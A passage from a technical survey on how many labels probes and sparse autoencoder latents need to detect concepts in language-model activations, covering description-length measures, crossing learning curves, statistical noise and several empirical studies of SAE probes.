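$$t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 per cent of the data and so on, roughly doubling, up to 100 per cent. A probe that learns quickly compresses the early blocks well and so gets a shorter code.

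This total code length can separate probes that accuracy at the full budget can't. Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every word an arbitrary label. A probe on the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, was more accurate on the arbitrary labels (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 per cent). But the code for the arbitrary labels was longer, at 302 kilobits against 173, because the probe needed far more examples to memorise the words than to learn a regularity. The code length was also more stable across random seeds. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one seed and layer 2 with another, but the layers' code lengths stayed in the same order and well apart.

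Whitney and colleagues object that both of these measures depend on how much data the evaluator happens to have. If the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label, the description length also grows without limit as $n$ grows. They propose choosing a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a loss low enough to count as having solved the task, and measuring what it costs to get there. Epsilon sample complexity is the number of labels needed:

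$$m_{\varepsilon\text{SC}} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Surplus description length is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$:

$$m_{\text{SDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon).$$

If the data run out before the curve reaches $\varepsilon$, the evaluator reports a lower bound, such as "more than 60 labels".

They tried all four on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with three representations of the images. At 60 labels, the code from a network trained to compress and regenerate the digits had the lowest loss, 0.70, against 0.88 for features from a network trained on photographs and 1.54 for raw pixels. At 31,936 labels, the compressed code had the highest loss, 0.13, against 0.10 for the pixels and 0.05 for the photograph features. The description length still ranked the compressed code slightly ahead of the pixels at 31,936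 labels, because it includes the losses at smaller label counts. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the photograph features needed 3,395 labels and the pixels needed 31,936, while the compressed code did not reach that loss at any label count tested.

These label counts are approximate. Whitney and colleagues measured the loss at about 20 values of $n$ and reported the first value at which it fell below $\varepsilon$, so the true crossing lies between that value and the one before it. If each value of $n$ is double the previous one, the reported count can be almost twice the true one.

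Their estimators also assume that loss never rises when labels are added. Yan and colleagues tested this on 72 curated tabular datasets and found that about 11 per cent of curves got significantly worse somewhere. They found some misbehaviour in 5.3 per cent of logistic regression curves, which is little cause for concern because their test allows up to 5 per cent false alarms. The rate was 7.9 per cent for nearest centroid, which assigns an example to the class with the closer average and so amounts to difference-in-means with a cut-off halfway between the classes. It was 37.7 per cent for linear discriminant analysis, a related method that also corrects for correlations between the inputs. That method's error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of inputs, so if fitted to 128 latents it might perform worst near 128 labels, in the middle of a typical plot. If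 a curve dips below $\varepsilon$ and comes back up, the first $n$ that reaches $\varepsilon$ is a poor guide to how many labels to collect.

### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues constructed a case in which the representation that scores better, by either the loss at $n$ or the description length, changes as the amount of data grows. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ random bits. A hidden rule $s$ selects some of the positions, and the label $y$ is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones. If $s$ selects the first and third of three bits, the input 110 has label 1 and the input 101 has label 0.

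One representation is a single bit, the label flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the other is the raw bits of $x$. A learner with the noisy label can predict that bit and be right with probability $1 - \alpha$, however much data it gets. A learner with the raw bits can treat each labelled example as a linear equation in $s$ and solve for $s$ exactly by Gaussian elimination once it has $d$ independent equations.

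Take $d = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. After 10 examples, the raw-data learner can deduce the label of a new input only if that input is a combination of inputs it has seen. At most $2^{10}$ of the $2^{20}$ possible inputs are, so it has to guess on all but about one in a thousand. Its accuracy is therefore about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent from the noisy label. After 30 examples, the chance that the equations still don't determine $s$ is below $2^{-10}$, so the raw data give almost 100 per cent accuracy, while the noisy label still gives 90.

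Description length starts to favor the raw data later than predictive performance does. A new example adds nothing to the raw-data learner's code if it is a combination of earlier examples, and 1 bit if it is independent of them. At most 20 examples can be independent, so this total stops at about 20 bits. The noisy label adds 0.47 bits with every example, so its total passes 20 bits after a little over 40 examples. Between roughly 20 and 40 labels, the raw data give the better predictor, but the noisy label still has the shorter code.

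The $\varepsilon$ measures depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on the size of the dataset. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy label succeeds immediately and the raw data need about 20 labels. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw data need a few more labels and the noisy label never succeeds. Whitney and colleagues consider this an improvement because users can choose $\varepsilon$ to fit their needs, such as an object detector that must be right on 80 per cent of frames. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as $\varepsilon$.

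A curve measures a representation together with a learning algorithm, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a linear probe on the raw bits would never learn the rule when $s$ selects two or more positions, because no single bit then carries any information about the label.

The noisy label is a fair model of a bridge latent that fires on most bridge passages and a few others. Such a latent is useful with very few labels, and more labels don't improve it. Logistic regression on the full activations is closer to the raw bits, because it needs more labels to become useful but improves more as labels are added.

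### Choosing a summary when curves cross

Crossing curves are common outside constructed examples. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. In those cases, the simpler logistic regression did better on small samples and the trees did better on large ones. They also cite a comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression in which the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

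Suppose two bridge detectors have these average scores.

| Labels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | .70 | .74 | .78 | .81 | .83 | .84 | .85 | .85 |
| Method B | .55 | .60 | .68 | .77 | .84 | .89 | .92 | .94 |

A is ahead up to 16 labels and B is ahead from 32 on. To summarize each curve in a single number, a researcher might join the points with straight lines and divide the area underneath by the width, which gives the curve's mean height. This mean depends on the scale of the label axis. On a logarithmic axis, each of the seven doublings has the same weight, so going from 2 to 4 labels counts as much as going from 128 to 256. On a linear axis, the step from 128 to 256 covers 128 of the 254 labels and gets about half the total weight.

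| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height, logarithmic axis | .804 | .778 | A |
| Mean height, linear axis | .841 | .894 | B |
| Labels needed to reach .80 | 16 | 32 | A |
| Labels needed to reach .90 | more than 256 | 128 | B |

The linear and logarithmic areas under the curve are both reasonable summaries. Viering and Loog point out that an area under the curve makes the "curious assumption" that all sample sizes are equally likely, which is true of the linear version. The logarithmic version, which *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare sparse autoencoders, treats all doublings of the number of labels as equally likely. Someone who expects to have about 16 labels can read the curve at 16 instead of using either average.

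The range of label budgets matters as much as the axis. If the researcher drops the points at 2 and 4 labels, perhaps because they look noisy, B wins on the logarithmic axis too, by .846 to .829. If she stops at 64 labels instead, A wins even on the linear axis, by .817 to .808. If she continues to 1,024 labels and both curves stay flat, the means on the logarithmic axis are exactly equal. A researcher who sees the curves before choosing a summary can find a defensible one that favors either method, without meaning to cheat. She therefore has to choose the range, the axis and any target score in advance, and publish the whole curve beside the summary.

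Hoiem and colleagues offer a summary that keeps some of the shape. They report the error $e_N$ at a chosen budget $N$ together with a "data-reliance" $\beta_N$, which measures how much the error depends on the amount of data. With $d$ times as much data, the error is approximately

$$e(dN) \approx e_N + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - 1\right)\beta_N.$$

Four times the data therefore lowers the error by half of $\beta_N$, and a quarter of the data raises it by all of $\beta_N$. At 32 labels, detector A has an error of .17 and detector B has .16. Their scores at 32 and 128 labels give a data-reliance of .04 for A and .16 for B. The formula predicts errors of .21 and .32 at 8 labels, and the actual errors are .22 and .32. Two numbers per method are enough to show that the curves cross near 32 labels and which method is ahead on each side.

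The approximation gets worse further away. At 2 labels it predicts an error of .64 for B, which is worse than guessing, but the actual error is .45. It was developed on image classifiers with at least 25 images per class, so it is of little use for the first few labels.

Crossings can also mislead researchers who test many methods on little data and keep only the promising ones. Yan and colleagues ran a procedure that starts all candidates on small training sets, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. When the candidates' curves rarely crossed, the procedure almost always selected the best or second-best method. It did so less often when the curves crossed frequently. In the example, a trial run at 16 labels would have eliminated B.

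### Noise at small budgets

Scores vary most where labels are fewest, which is also where a label-budget test is most interesting. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance of the measured error as

$$\sigma_n^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ comes from random initialisation and training, and $\hat{\sigma}^2/n$ from the choice of labelled examples. They checked this form on many image networks. Difference-in-means has no random initialisation, so nearly all of its variation comes from the labels.

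Suppose that at 4 labels each detector's score has a standard deviation of .12 across draws. With five separate draws for each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about .076. The gap of .14 between A and B is less than twice that, so it could be luck.

It helps to give both methods the same label sets and average the differences. An unrepresentative set of four passages tends to hurt both methods, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $k$ draws is

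$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{k}.$$

With a correlation of .8, five paired draws are as informative as 25 unpaired ones. Yan and colleagues used paired tests, with the same seeds at each training size. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because someone who tests 20 budgets for a gap at the 5 per cent level should expect about one false positive.

At 32 labels the gap between A and B is .01, and the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about .042. To get a standard error of .005, half the gap, the researcher would still need about 29 paired draws, compared with 144 unpaired ones. Most papers use far fewer, so they can usually show that two curves cross, but not at how many labels.

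The plot should also show the standard deviation between draws, in addition to the uncertainty of the mean. Someone who labels four passages has only one set of four, and the standard deviation shows how far her result is likely to fall from the average over many draws. She may be better off with a method that has a slightly lower mean and a much smaller spread.

### Averaging over concepts

Most benchmarks cover many concepts and average their curves. Viering and Loog call the result a problem-average curve. It estimates how a method performs on a concept picked at random from the benchmark, but very different sets of curves can have the same average.

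Averaging over concepts can hide large differences between methods. If a latent-based detector beats a probe by .20 on three concepts out of ten at 16 labels and loses by .09 on the other seven, the average difference is −.003. That looks like a tie on every concept, even though the detector would be well worth using for the three concepts and a bad choice for the seven. The average can also hide the shape of the curves. If one concept jumps from .60 to .95 at 8 labels and another makes the same jump at 64, the average curve rises in two smaller steps and sits at about .78 between them, a score that neither concept has at any point.

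A large win on a few concepts is useful only if someone can tell in advance which concepts they are. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with sparse autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices. Adding a method that wins on some concepts improves the result only if there are enough labels to show when to choose it. At small budgets there may not be, because small validation sets are unreliable, as Oliver and colleagues found.

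Picking out the wins afterwards can mistake chance differences for real ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets. If two methods were equally good on all of them and each measured difference had a standard error of .03, the largest difference would still be expected to favour one method by about .08. To check whether such a win is real, the researcher has to repeat the comparison with newly drawn labels for that concept, and preferably with new test passages, since the old ones helped to select the win.

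## Do sparse autoencoder features need fewer labels?

In theory, an SAE could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, because the labels only have to identify a latent that the dictionary already contains. In the largest experiment on language models, SAEs did not reduce the number needed on average. Three other studies report gains, but only one compared SAE latents with raw activations at several label budgets.

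### Picking one latent out of a dictionary

Treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector that either fires on a passage or doesn't. Suppose one latent fires on exactly the passages that mention a bridge, and every other latent behaves like a coin flip, independently for each passage. A coin-flip latent agrees with all $n$ labels with probability $1/2^n$, so the expected number of false perfect matches in a dictionary of $W$ latents is about

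$$\frac{W}{2^n}.$$

| Labels | 4 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, 16,384 latents | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
| False matches, 1,048,576 latents | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.016 |

With 16,384 latents, 20 labels almost always single out the right one. With about a million, 20 labels leave one false match on average, and it takes six more labels to bring the figure back down to 0.016. The larger dictionary is 64 times the size, and $2^6 = 64$. In general, keeping the expected number of false matches below $\delta$ takes $\log_2(W/\delta)$ labels, so the requirement grows with the logarithm of the dictionary size. (The arithmetic holds for any long list of detectors, even random ones, and a later section looks at random dictionaries as a control.)

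If the concept corresponds to a combination of latents, the researcher has to search over sets of them. There are about $2^{27}$ pairs among 16,384 latents, so a rule such as "fires if either latent fires" needs about 33 labels to reach the same 0.016. For sets of $k$ latents chosen from $W$, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $k \log_2 W$.

In practice, sparse regression gets a similar effect without searching through all the sets. It adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that logistic regression with this penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. He also proved that every rotation-invariant learner needs, on some problems, a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A learner is rotation-invariant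 if its predictions stay the same when all the training and test inputs are rotated together, as is true of difference-in-means and logistic regression with the usual squared penalty.

Difference-in-means shows where the extra labels go. Suppose an activation consists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. One of them always matches the label, and the rest are coin flips. With $n$ labels, half of them positive, the method gives the useful number a weight of 2. It gives each useless number a weight that is zero on average but has a variance of $4/n$. On a new passage, the useful number adds 2 or −2 to the score, and the useless ones together add noise with a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{d/n}$. The share of passages that the method classifies correctly is therefore about

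$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n/d}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The model that Wang and colleagues used has $d = 4{,}096$. At that size, 20 labels give an accuracy of 53 per cent, and reaching 84 per cent takes 4,096 labels. Someone who instead looked for a single number that matched all 20 labels would expect 0.004 false matches and would almost certainly find the right one.

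Real probes do much better than this example, as difference-in-means did on AxBench. The example is close to a worst case because the concept moves the activations no more than each source of noise does. If the useful number is $+g$ or $-g$ while the others stay at +1 or −1, the labels needed for 84 per cent accuracy fall to $d/g^4$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 51 labels for $g = 3$ and 7 for $g = 5$. Activations also vary far more along some directions than others, which reduces the number of dimensions that matter.

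So the saving in labels should be large only for concepts that change the activations slightly. But SAE training penalises every active latent, so the SAE may not learn a latent for a direction that contributes little to the activations. The concepts for which a dedicated latent would save the most labels may therefore be the least likely to have one.

### How real latents differ from coin flips

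Real latents fire on far fewer than half of inputs, so fewer of them match a set of labels by chance. In the dictionaries that Wang and colleagues trained, about 128 of the 65,536 latents fire on each input, or 0.2 per cent. If every latent fired independently at that rate, a given latent would fire on two bridge passages and on neither of two others with a probability of about 4 in a million. The whole dictionary would then have an expected 0.25 false matches, compared with 4,096 if each latent fired half the time.

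Independence is the less plausible assumption. If the bridge passages in a dataset are also longer, or more often come from travel writing, then latents that track length or travel writing will match the labels too, and more labels from the same dataset won't rule them out. Kantamneni and colleagues found several such cases. One latent separated each of three news topics from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.99, which they attributed to text length. Another distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops. In that dataset, the AI passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A logistic regression probe on the activations also responded to punctuation, so SAEs are not unusually prone to this error.

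The right latent also makes mistakes. Suppose the bridge latent agrees with the label on 90 per cent of passages. On 20 labels it typically gets two wrong, and a latent that guesses at random does at least that well with probability $211/2^{20}$. Among 16,384 such latents, about three would do at least as well by chance. With 30 labels, the expected number falls to 0.07. Allowing for these mistakes therefore raises the requirement from about 20 labels to about 30, which is still modest.

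A bigger difficulty is that many concepts don't correspond to a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on between 1 and 512 latents and found that scores on almost all of their datasets kept rising, usually smoothly, as they added more. Under the coin-flip assumption, identifying a set of 16 latents among 16,384 takes roughly 180 labels. A probe can do well without finding exactly the right set, but it still needs more than a handful of labels.

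### From occasional wins to no average gain

In preliminary results from 2024, covering about 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27 per cent of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 labels. The probes' biggest wins and biggest losses both came at small label budgets. At that stage, the team concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition for people with scarce or partly wrong labels.

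A count of wins can't support that conclusion by itself. A method that is slightly worse on average but more variable will still win a fair share of comparisons, especially where scores are noisiest. The team had also chosen one SAE, with a million latents, because it won most often on the test data. (They favoured the baselines in a similar way, by taking whichever of the five had the best test score each time.)

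The 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the count with the "quiver of arrows" comparison described in the previous section, between a toolkit with SAE probes and one without them. Unlike the earlier design, this comparison chooses methods by their validation scores, not their test scores.

Suppose that on a bridge dataset with 16 labels, logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.85 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.82. Adding the SAE probe to the toolkit then lowers the test score by 0.03, because the researcher picks the probe for its higher validation score. If the SAE probe had the better test score but the worse validation score, adding it would not improve the result, because the researcher would still pick logistic regression.

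The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, each with ten candidate settings. The SAE probes used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and kept 16 or 128 of them. The researchers chose all settings using only the labels in the budget. With three or fewer labels, they had to choose on the training examples themselves. With 4 to 12 labels they held out two at a time, with 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, and with more than 128 they set aside a fifth of the data.

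With up to 1,024 labels per dataset, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. When the researchers cut the budget, SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of the 20 budget sizes. The same was true with unequal class sizes and with randomly flipped labels. For the flipped labels, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation on wrong labels would be misleading. Results on a Llama model were similar to those on the main Gemma model. Eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 showed a slight upward trend on a smaller Gemma model, but it wasn't statistically significant.

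At the smallest label budgets, several methods usually had perfect validation scores, so tie-breaking determined most of the choices. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, starting with the smallest dictionary and the larger number of latents. The results with very few labels are therefore close to a direct comparison of that SAE probe with the best available baseline, and they would have shown an advantage if the SAE probe had been clearly better.

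A fair objection is that adding six SAE probes gives the selection procedure six more chances to pick a probe that looks good by luck. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without using validation to select either. The SAE probes still did worse. The researchers also admit to a small leak in the SAE probes' favor, since they chose the SAEs and the numbers of latents partly by average test scores.

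The study doesn't quite test the theory in its most favourable form. At small budgets, Kantamneni and colleagues used probes on 16 or 128 latents, never on just one. They ranked latents by the raw difference between their average values for the two classes, so with four labels, a latent that happens to fire strongly on one bridge passage can outrank one that fires weakly on both. A probe with 128 inputs and four labels also has far more weights than examples, although the penalty on absolute weights reduces the problem. A test of the $W/2^n$ argument would pick one latent by how consistently it separates the labels and plot its score from 2 to 50 labels.

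### How a weak baseline produces a win

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at why earlier work had been more positive. Anthropic researchers had found that SAE probes slightly beat activation probes on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. They had taken each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text, rather than using only the last token, and had done the same for each dimension of the raw activations in the baseline. Taking the maximum suits latents, which fire on particular tokens, but not raw activations, whose individual dimensions probably have no special meaning.

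To measure the effect, Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents over tokens on a random sample of their datasets. Against probes on the last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baselines a better way to use all the tokens, which they call an attention-pooled probe. It computes

$$\left[\text{softmax}_t(h_t \cdot q)\right] \cdot \left[h_t \cdot v\right],$$

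where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ scores the tokens for the concept. With this probe available, and with validation choosing between last-token and pooled versions on both sides, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the apparent wins had come from the baseline's handling of tokens. (They describe a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.)

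A similar question applies to a result that Kantamneni and colleagues cite. Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related data, but their SAE probes pooled over tokens and used the whole dictionary, with each latent converted to a binary value, while the baseline probes used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried binary values, the SAE probes performed worse.

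### When the latent is narrower than the concept

A latent can score well on a dataset while detecting the wrong concept. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and a single latent in the 131,000-latent dictionary does this with an AUROC of about 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one, so it detects the English phrase rather than mentions of living rooms.

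Someone who picked this latent using ten English labels would see a nearly perfect learning curve on English tests, and those labels could not have revealed the problem. On eight datasets with altered test texts, including translations and famous names with changed spelling, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. The restriction that makes a latent quick to find also keeps it from adapting. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" latent does fire in several languages, so generalization across languages varies between latents and perhaps between dictionaries.

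In at least one case the restriction helped. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and the majority disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, one latent from the million-latent dictionary agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did, and a probe on 128 latents fell in between. The regression had learned from the wrong labels, which had less effect on the single latent because it has almost nothing to adjust. Over all the sentences, the three had about the same accuracy, so the single latent must have been less accurate on the undisputed ones. The vote may also be wrong in places, since Kantamneni and colleagues mention that native speakers disagreed with only 13 per cent of the labels in an earlier check.

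### A supervised method on a few dozen examples

Even where the dictionary has a good latent, it can save labels only if the competing method needs many. AxBench gives some evidence on this through ReFT-r1, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced to detect and steer with the same direction. ReFT-r1 learns one vector $w$ per concept. Its detection score for a token with activation $h_i$ is

$$\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w),$$

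the same form as a latent in an SAE, but fitted to labelled examples of a named concept. To steer during training, it averages the $k$ largest of these scores in the text, multiplies $w$ by that average and adds the result to every activation. Training adjusts $w$ so that the steered model becomes more likely to produce the responses in which the concept appears. The examples therefore have two uses. They show which activations go with the concept, and they show which change to the activations produces it.

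Wu and colleagues varied the training set from 6 to 144 examples and found that scores level off before 144. They kept the set small so that supervised methods would be a practical alternative to SAEs. The curve is for a supervised method, and the label-chosen latent in AxBench used all 144 examples, so we can't tell which method is ahead at six. By the arithmetic above, a few dozen labels should have been enough to find a latent nearly as good. But if a supervised direction is also close to its best after a few dozen, the SAE can outperform it only in a narrow range of budgets.

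That may be partly due to the data. AxBench's positive examples are texts in which GPT-4o-mini worked the concept into its answer, so the concept is usually prominent. This corresponds to a large $g$ in the earlier example, where supervised methods need few labels. The curve might rise more slowly for a concept that people mention in passing.

### Three favourable cases

The result closest to showing that SAE features need fewer labels comes from biology. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) worked with ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Here a label is a laboratory measurement of how well a mutated protein works, such as how brightly it glows. These measurements are expensive, and no language model can supply them from the sequence alone. The researchers fine-tuned ESM2 on evolutionary relatives of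 each protein and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the fine-tuned model's activations. They fitted linear probes to 8, 24, 96 and 384 measured sequences, which are standard sizes for laboratory plates. The probes used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights. Their inputs were the SAE latents, the activations of the same layer or the model's output scores.

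They measured performance with the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted and measured rankings and is 1 when the two are identical. The scores below are averages of their results over the six sets of measurements, with the test sequences drawn at random.

| Probe input | 8 labels | 24 labels | 96 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | .287 | .417 | .585 | .668 |
| Layer activations | .265 | .387 | .553 | .662 |
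| Output scores | .188 | .310 | .442 | .547 |

The SAE probe scores higher on average than the layer probe at every budget, by .02 to .03 up to 96 labels and by less than .01 at 384. The theory predicts that the lead shrinks as labels accumulate, but the lead is small compared with the noise. At 8 labels, the scores for a single set of measurements vary between runs with a standard deviation of .13 to .22. At 24 labels, most of the lead comes from green fluorescent protein, where the SAE probe scored .38 and the layer probe .26. The probe on output scores did better than both, with .43. Over the other five sets, the SAE probe's average lead is about .01.

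Tsui and colleagues report that SAEs beat both alternatives in 67 per cent of these random-split comparisons. In the rounded scores, the SAE probe is ahead in 13 of 24 comparisons and tied for first in three more, which together make 67 per cent. Over all the ways they split the data, some of them harder than random splits, SAEs beat both alternatives in 58 per cent of comparisons. The SAE probe was ahead in 69 per cent of the tests on mutations at positions that never changed in training and on proteins with more mutations than the training examples. SAEs didn't help when the underlying model had little useful information, as when making predictions for proteins better than any in the training set.

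They also used the 24-label probes to design new proteins, by raising the latents with the largest weights and decoding the result into a sequence. SAE steering produced the best design for five of the six sets and tied on the sixth. But the competing designs came from a different search procedure, simulated annealing, so the differences could reflect the search as well as the latents. On one set, where the researchers could look up the true measurement of every design, SAE steering reached 3.89, random mutations 3.61 and the layer probe's search 1.69, which makes the layer probe's search a weak baseline.

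Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of chunk-level SAEs includes a proper few-label curve. An ordinary SAE encodes one token at a time, which tends to fill the dictionary with latents for particular words and formatting. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and encoded the average. One version, Cross-Chunk, is trained to predict the average activation of the neighbouring passage rather than reconstruct that of the passage it encodes. Two passages from the same document often share a subject but not wording, so this should favour latents that track subject matter.

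They then classified research papers into eight fields, from mathematics to quantitative finance, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled papers per field. They gave every type of SAE the same labelled papers and repeated the sampling five times. Cross-Chunk had the highest average over these budgets. It also led on papers from 2023 or later, with 82.9 per cent accuracy. Another test, with no fitted weights, gave each later paper the most common field among its ten nearest earlier papers. Cross-Chunk scored 77.4 per cent on this test, and the two token-level SAEs scored about 74.5 per cent.

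This comparison between kinds of SAE shows that the way a dictionary is trained affects how much can be done with a few labels. It doesn't show whether any of the dictionaries beats a probe on the averaged raw activations, which is the obvious baseline because the chunk-level SAEs take the same average as their input. Wang and colleagues also used one regularisation setting for every method at every budget, which may have suited some types of SAE better than others.

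The third case comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a 2025 project to find personal data, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. Labels weren't scarce, but for privacy reasons the developers could train only on synthetic messages, and they then tested on real ones.

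The researchers took activations from a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and classified each token with probes on either those activations or the latents of an SAE they had trained on English and Japanese text. The SAE probes lost much less recall than the activation probes when they moved from synthetic to real messages. They also beat extensively tuned attention-based probes, and generally held up better when the researchers deliberately mislabelled up to half of the personal-data tokens. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

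Goodfire also reports limits to this advantage. On English-only data from the training distribution, SAE probes did not beat activation probes. A DeBERTa model much smaller than the Llama model, fine-tuned on the same synthetic labels, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact extent of each item and beat them at finding at least half of it. Goodfire ran experiments on dataset size too, but its appendix, which covers language, label noise and the shift to real data, gives no learning curve. Goodfire also reports an F1 of 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for prompting the same Llama model. This is mainly evidence for reading activations instead of prompting, and most of the gain probably doesn't depend on the SAE.

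### What the favourable cases have in common

Sparse selection, the mechanism behind the theoretical argument, doesn't explain most of these gains. Tsui and colleagues used ridge regression, which is rotation-invariant. Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the whole dictionary, probably with the usual squared penalty. Neither method selects a few latents. If their latents made learning easier, it was because the SAE's encoder had changed the geometry of the data, for example by removing small activations as noise or by giving some features more weight. Kantamneni and colleagues, who did select latents and used the penalty that favours sparse solutions, found no gain.

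Goodfire's probe comes closer to the theory. It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split on one input at a time, so it benefits when individual inputs mean something. The main activation probe used boosted decision trees, which also split on single inputs. This may have weakened it, because the raw dimensions probably don't correspond to concepts. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier worked best for each type of input. But if Goodfire chose using synthetic messages, the trees could have done best on those and then transferred badly to real ones. Testing a logistic regression probe on the real messages would settle this.

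The baselines therefore differed in strength across the studies. Kantamneni and colleagues used five baseline methods with ten settings each, and added a method for combining tokens when they studied pooling. The protein study used the same simple probe on both representations, which compares them fairly but is less informative about what a practitioner could achieve. Goodfire tuned several alternatives, and one of them, the fine-tuned DeBERTa, matched its own method. The SAE's lead was small or absent against the most carefully tuned baselines, with the real Japanese and English messages as the main exception.

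Goodfire suggests other reasons for its different result. Its shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier work, its task classified tokens instead of whole texts, and its SAE had 8 latents per dimension of the activations, while earlier ones mostly had 32. A smaller SAE may split concepts into fewer pieces. Kantamneni and colleagues' results don't support that last explanation, since SAE size made little difference to their probes.

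The unlabelled training data seems a more promising explanation. Goodfire trained its SAE partly on Japanese text, and its advantage showed up in Japanese and mixed-language data but not in English alone. Tsui and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the relatives of each protein. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the Pile, a collection of text that includes research papers of the kind they went on to classify. Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, used existing general-purpose SAEs, and the "living room" latent failed in French, as one would expect if the SAE had been trained on too little of the relevant text. An SAE trained on unlabelled data from the task may therefore save labels for the same reason that semi-supervised learning sometimes does.

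One test would be to train two SAEs of the same size on the same model, one on general text and the other on text from the task. Both should be compared with a well-tuned probe at the same label budgets, and the probe should also be able to use the unlabelled text, for instance to find the main axes of variation before training on any labels. The protein study already controls for part of this, because its baseline used a model fine-tuned on the same relatives as the SAE. That may be one reason the SAE's lead is only .02 or .03.

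## What it takes for a concept to be held out

In a held-out test, researchers finish a method before they learn which concepts it will be tested on. The test is harder the more those concepts differ from anything used to develop the method, and researchers use "held out" for tests of very different difficulty.

### Five kinds of novelty

| What is new | What the method has already seen | A test for bridges |
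|---|---|---|
| The examples | Labelled passages from travel articles, some about bridges | More passages from the same articles |
| The distribution | The same travel articles | French court records that mention footbridges |
| The concept, but not the list | Labels for thousands of other descriptions of SAE latents | "Mentions of a bridge", another description on that list |
| The family of concepts | The same list without anything on structures, places or transport | "Mentions of a bridge" |
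| The concept and the person who chose it | Anything, as long as the designers have finished their work | A structural engineer asks for "passages that hint a bridge is unsafe" |

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from new examples of a known concept, which steering researchers call the held-in setting. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn written descriptions into steering vectors. Its held-in test uses 500 concepts from the training list with instructions the network has not seen. A good score on this test rules out memorised passages as the explanation, but it is weak evidence that the network works on other concepts.

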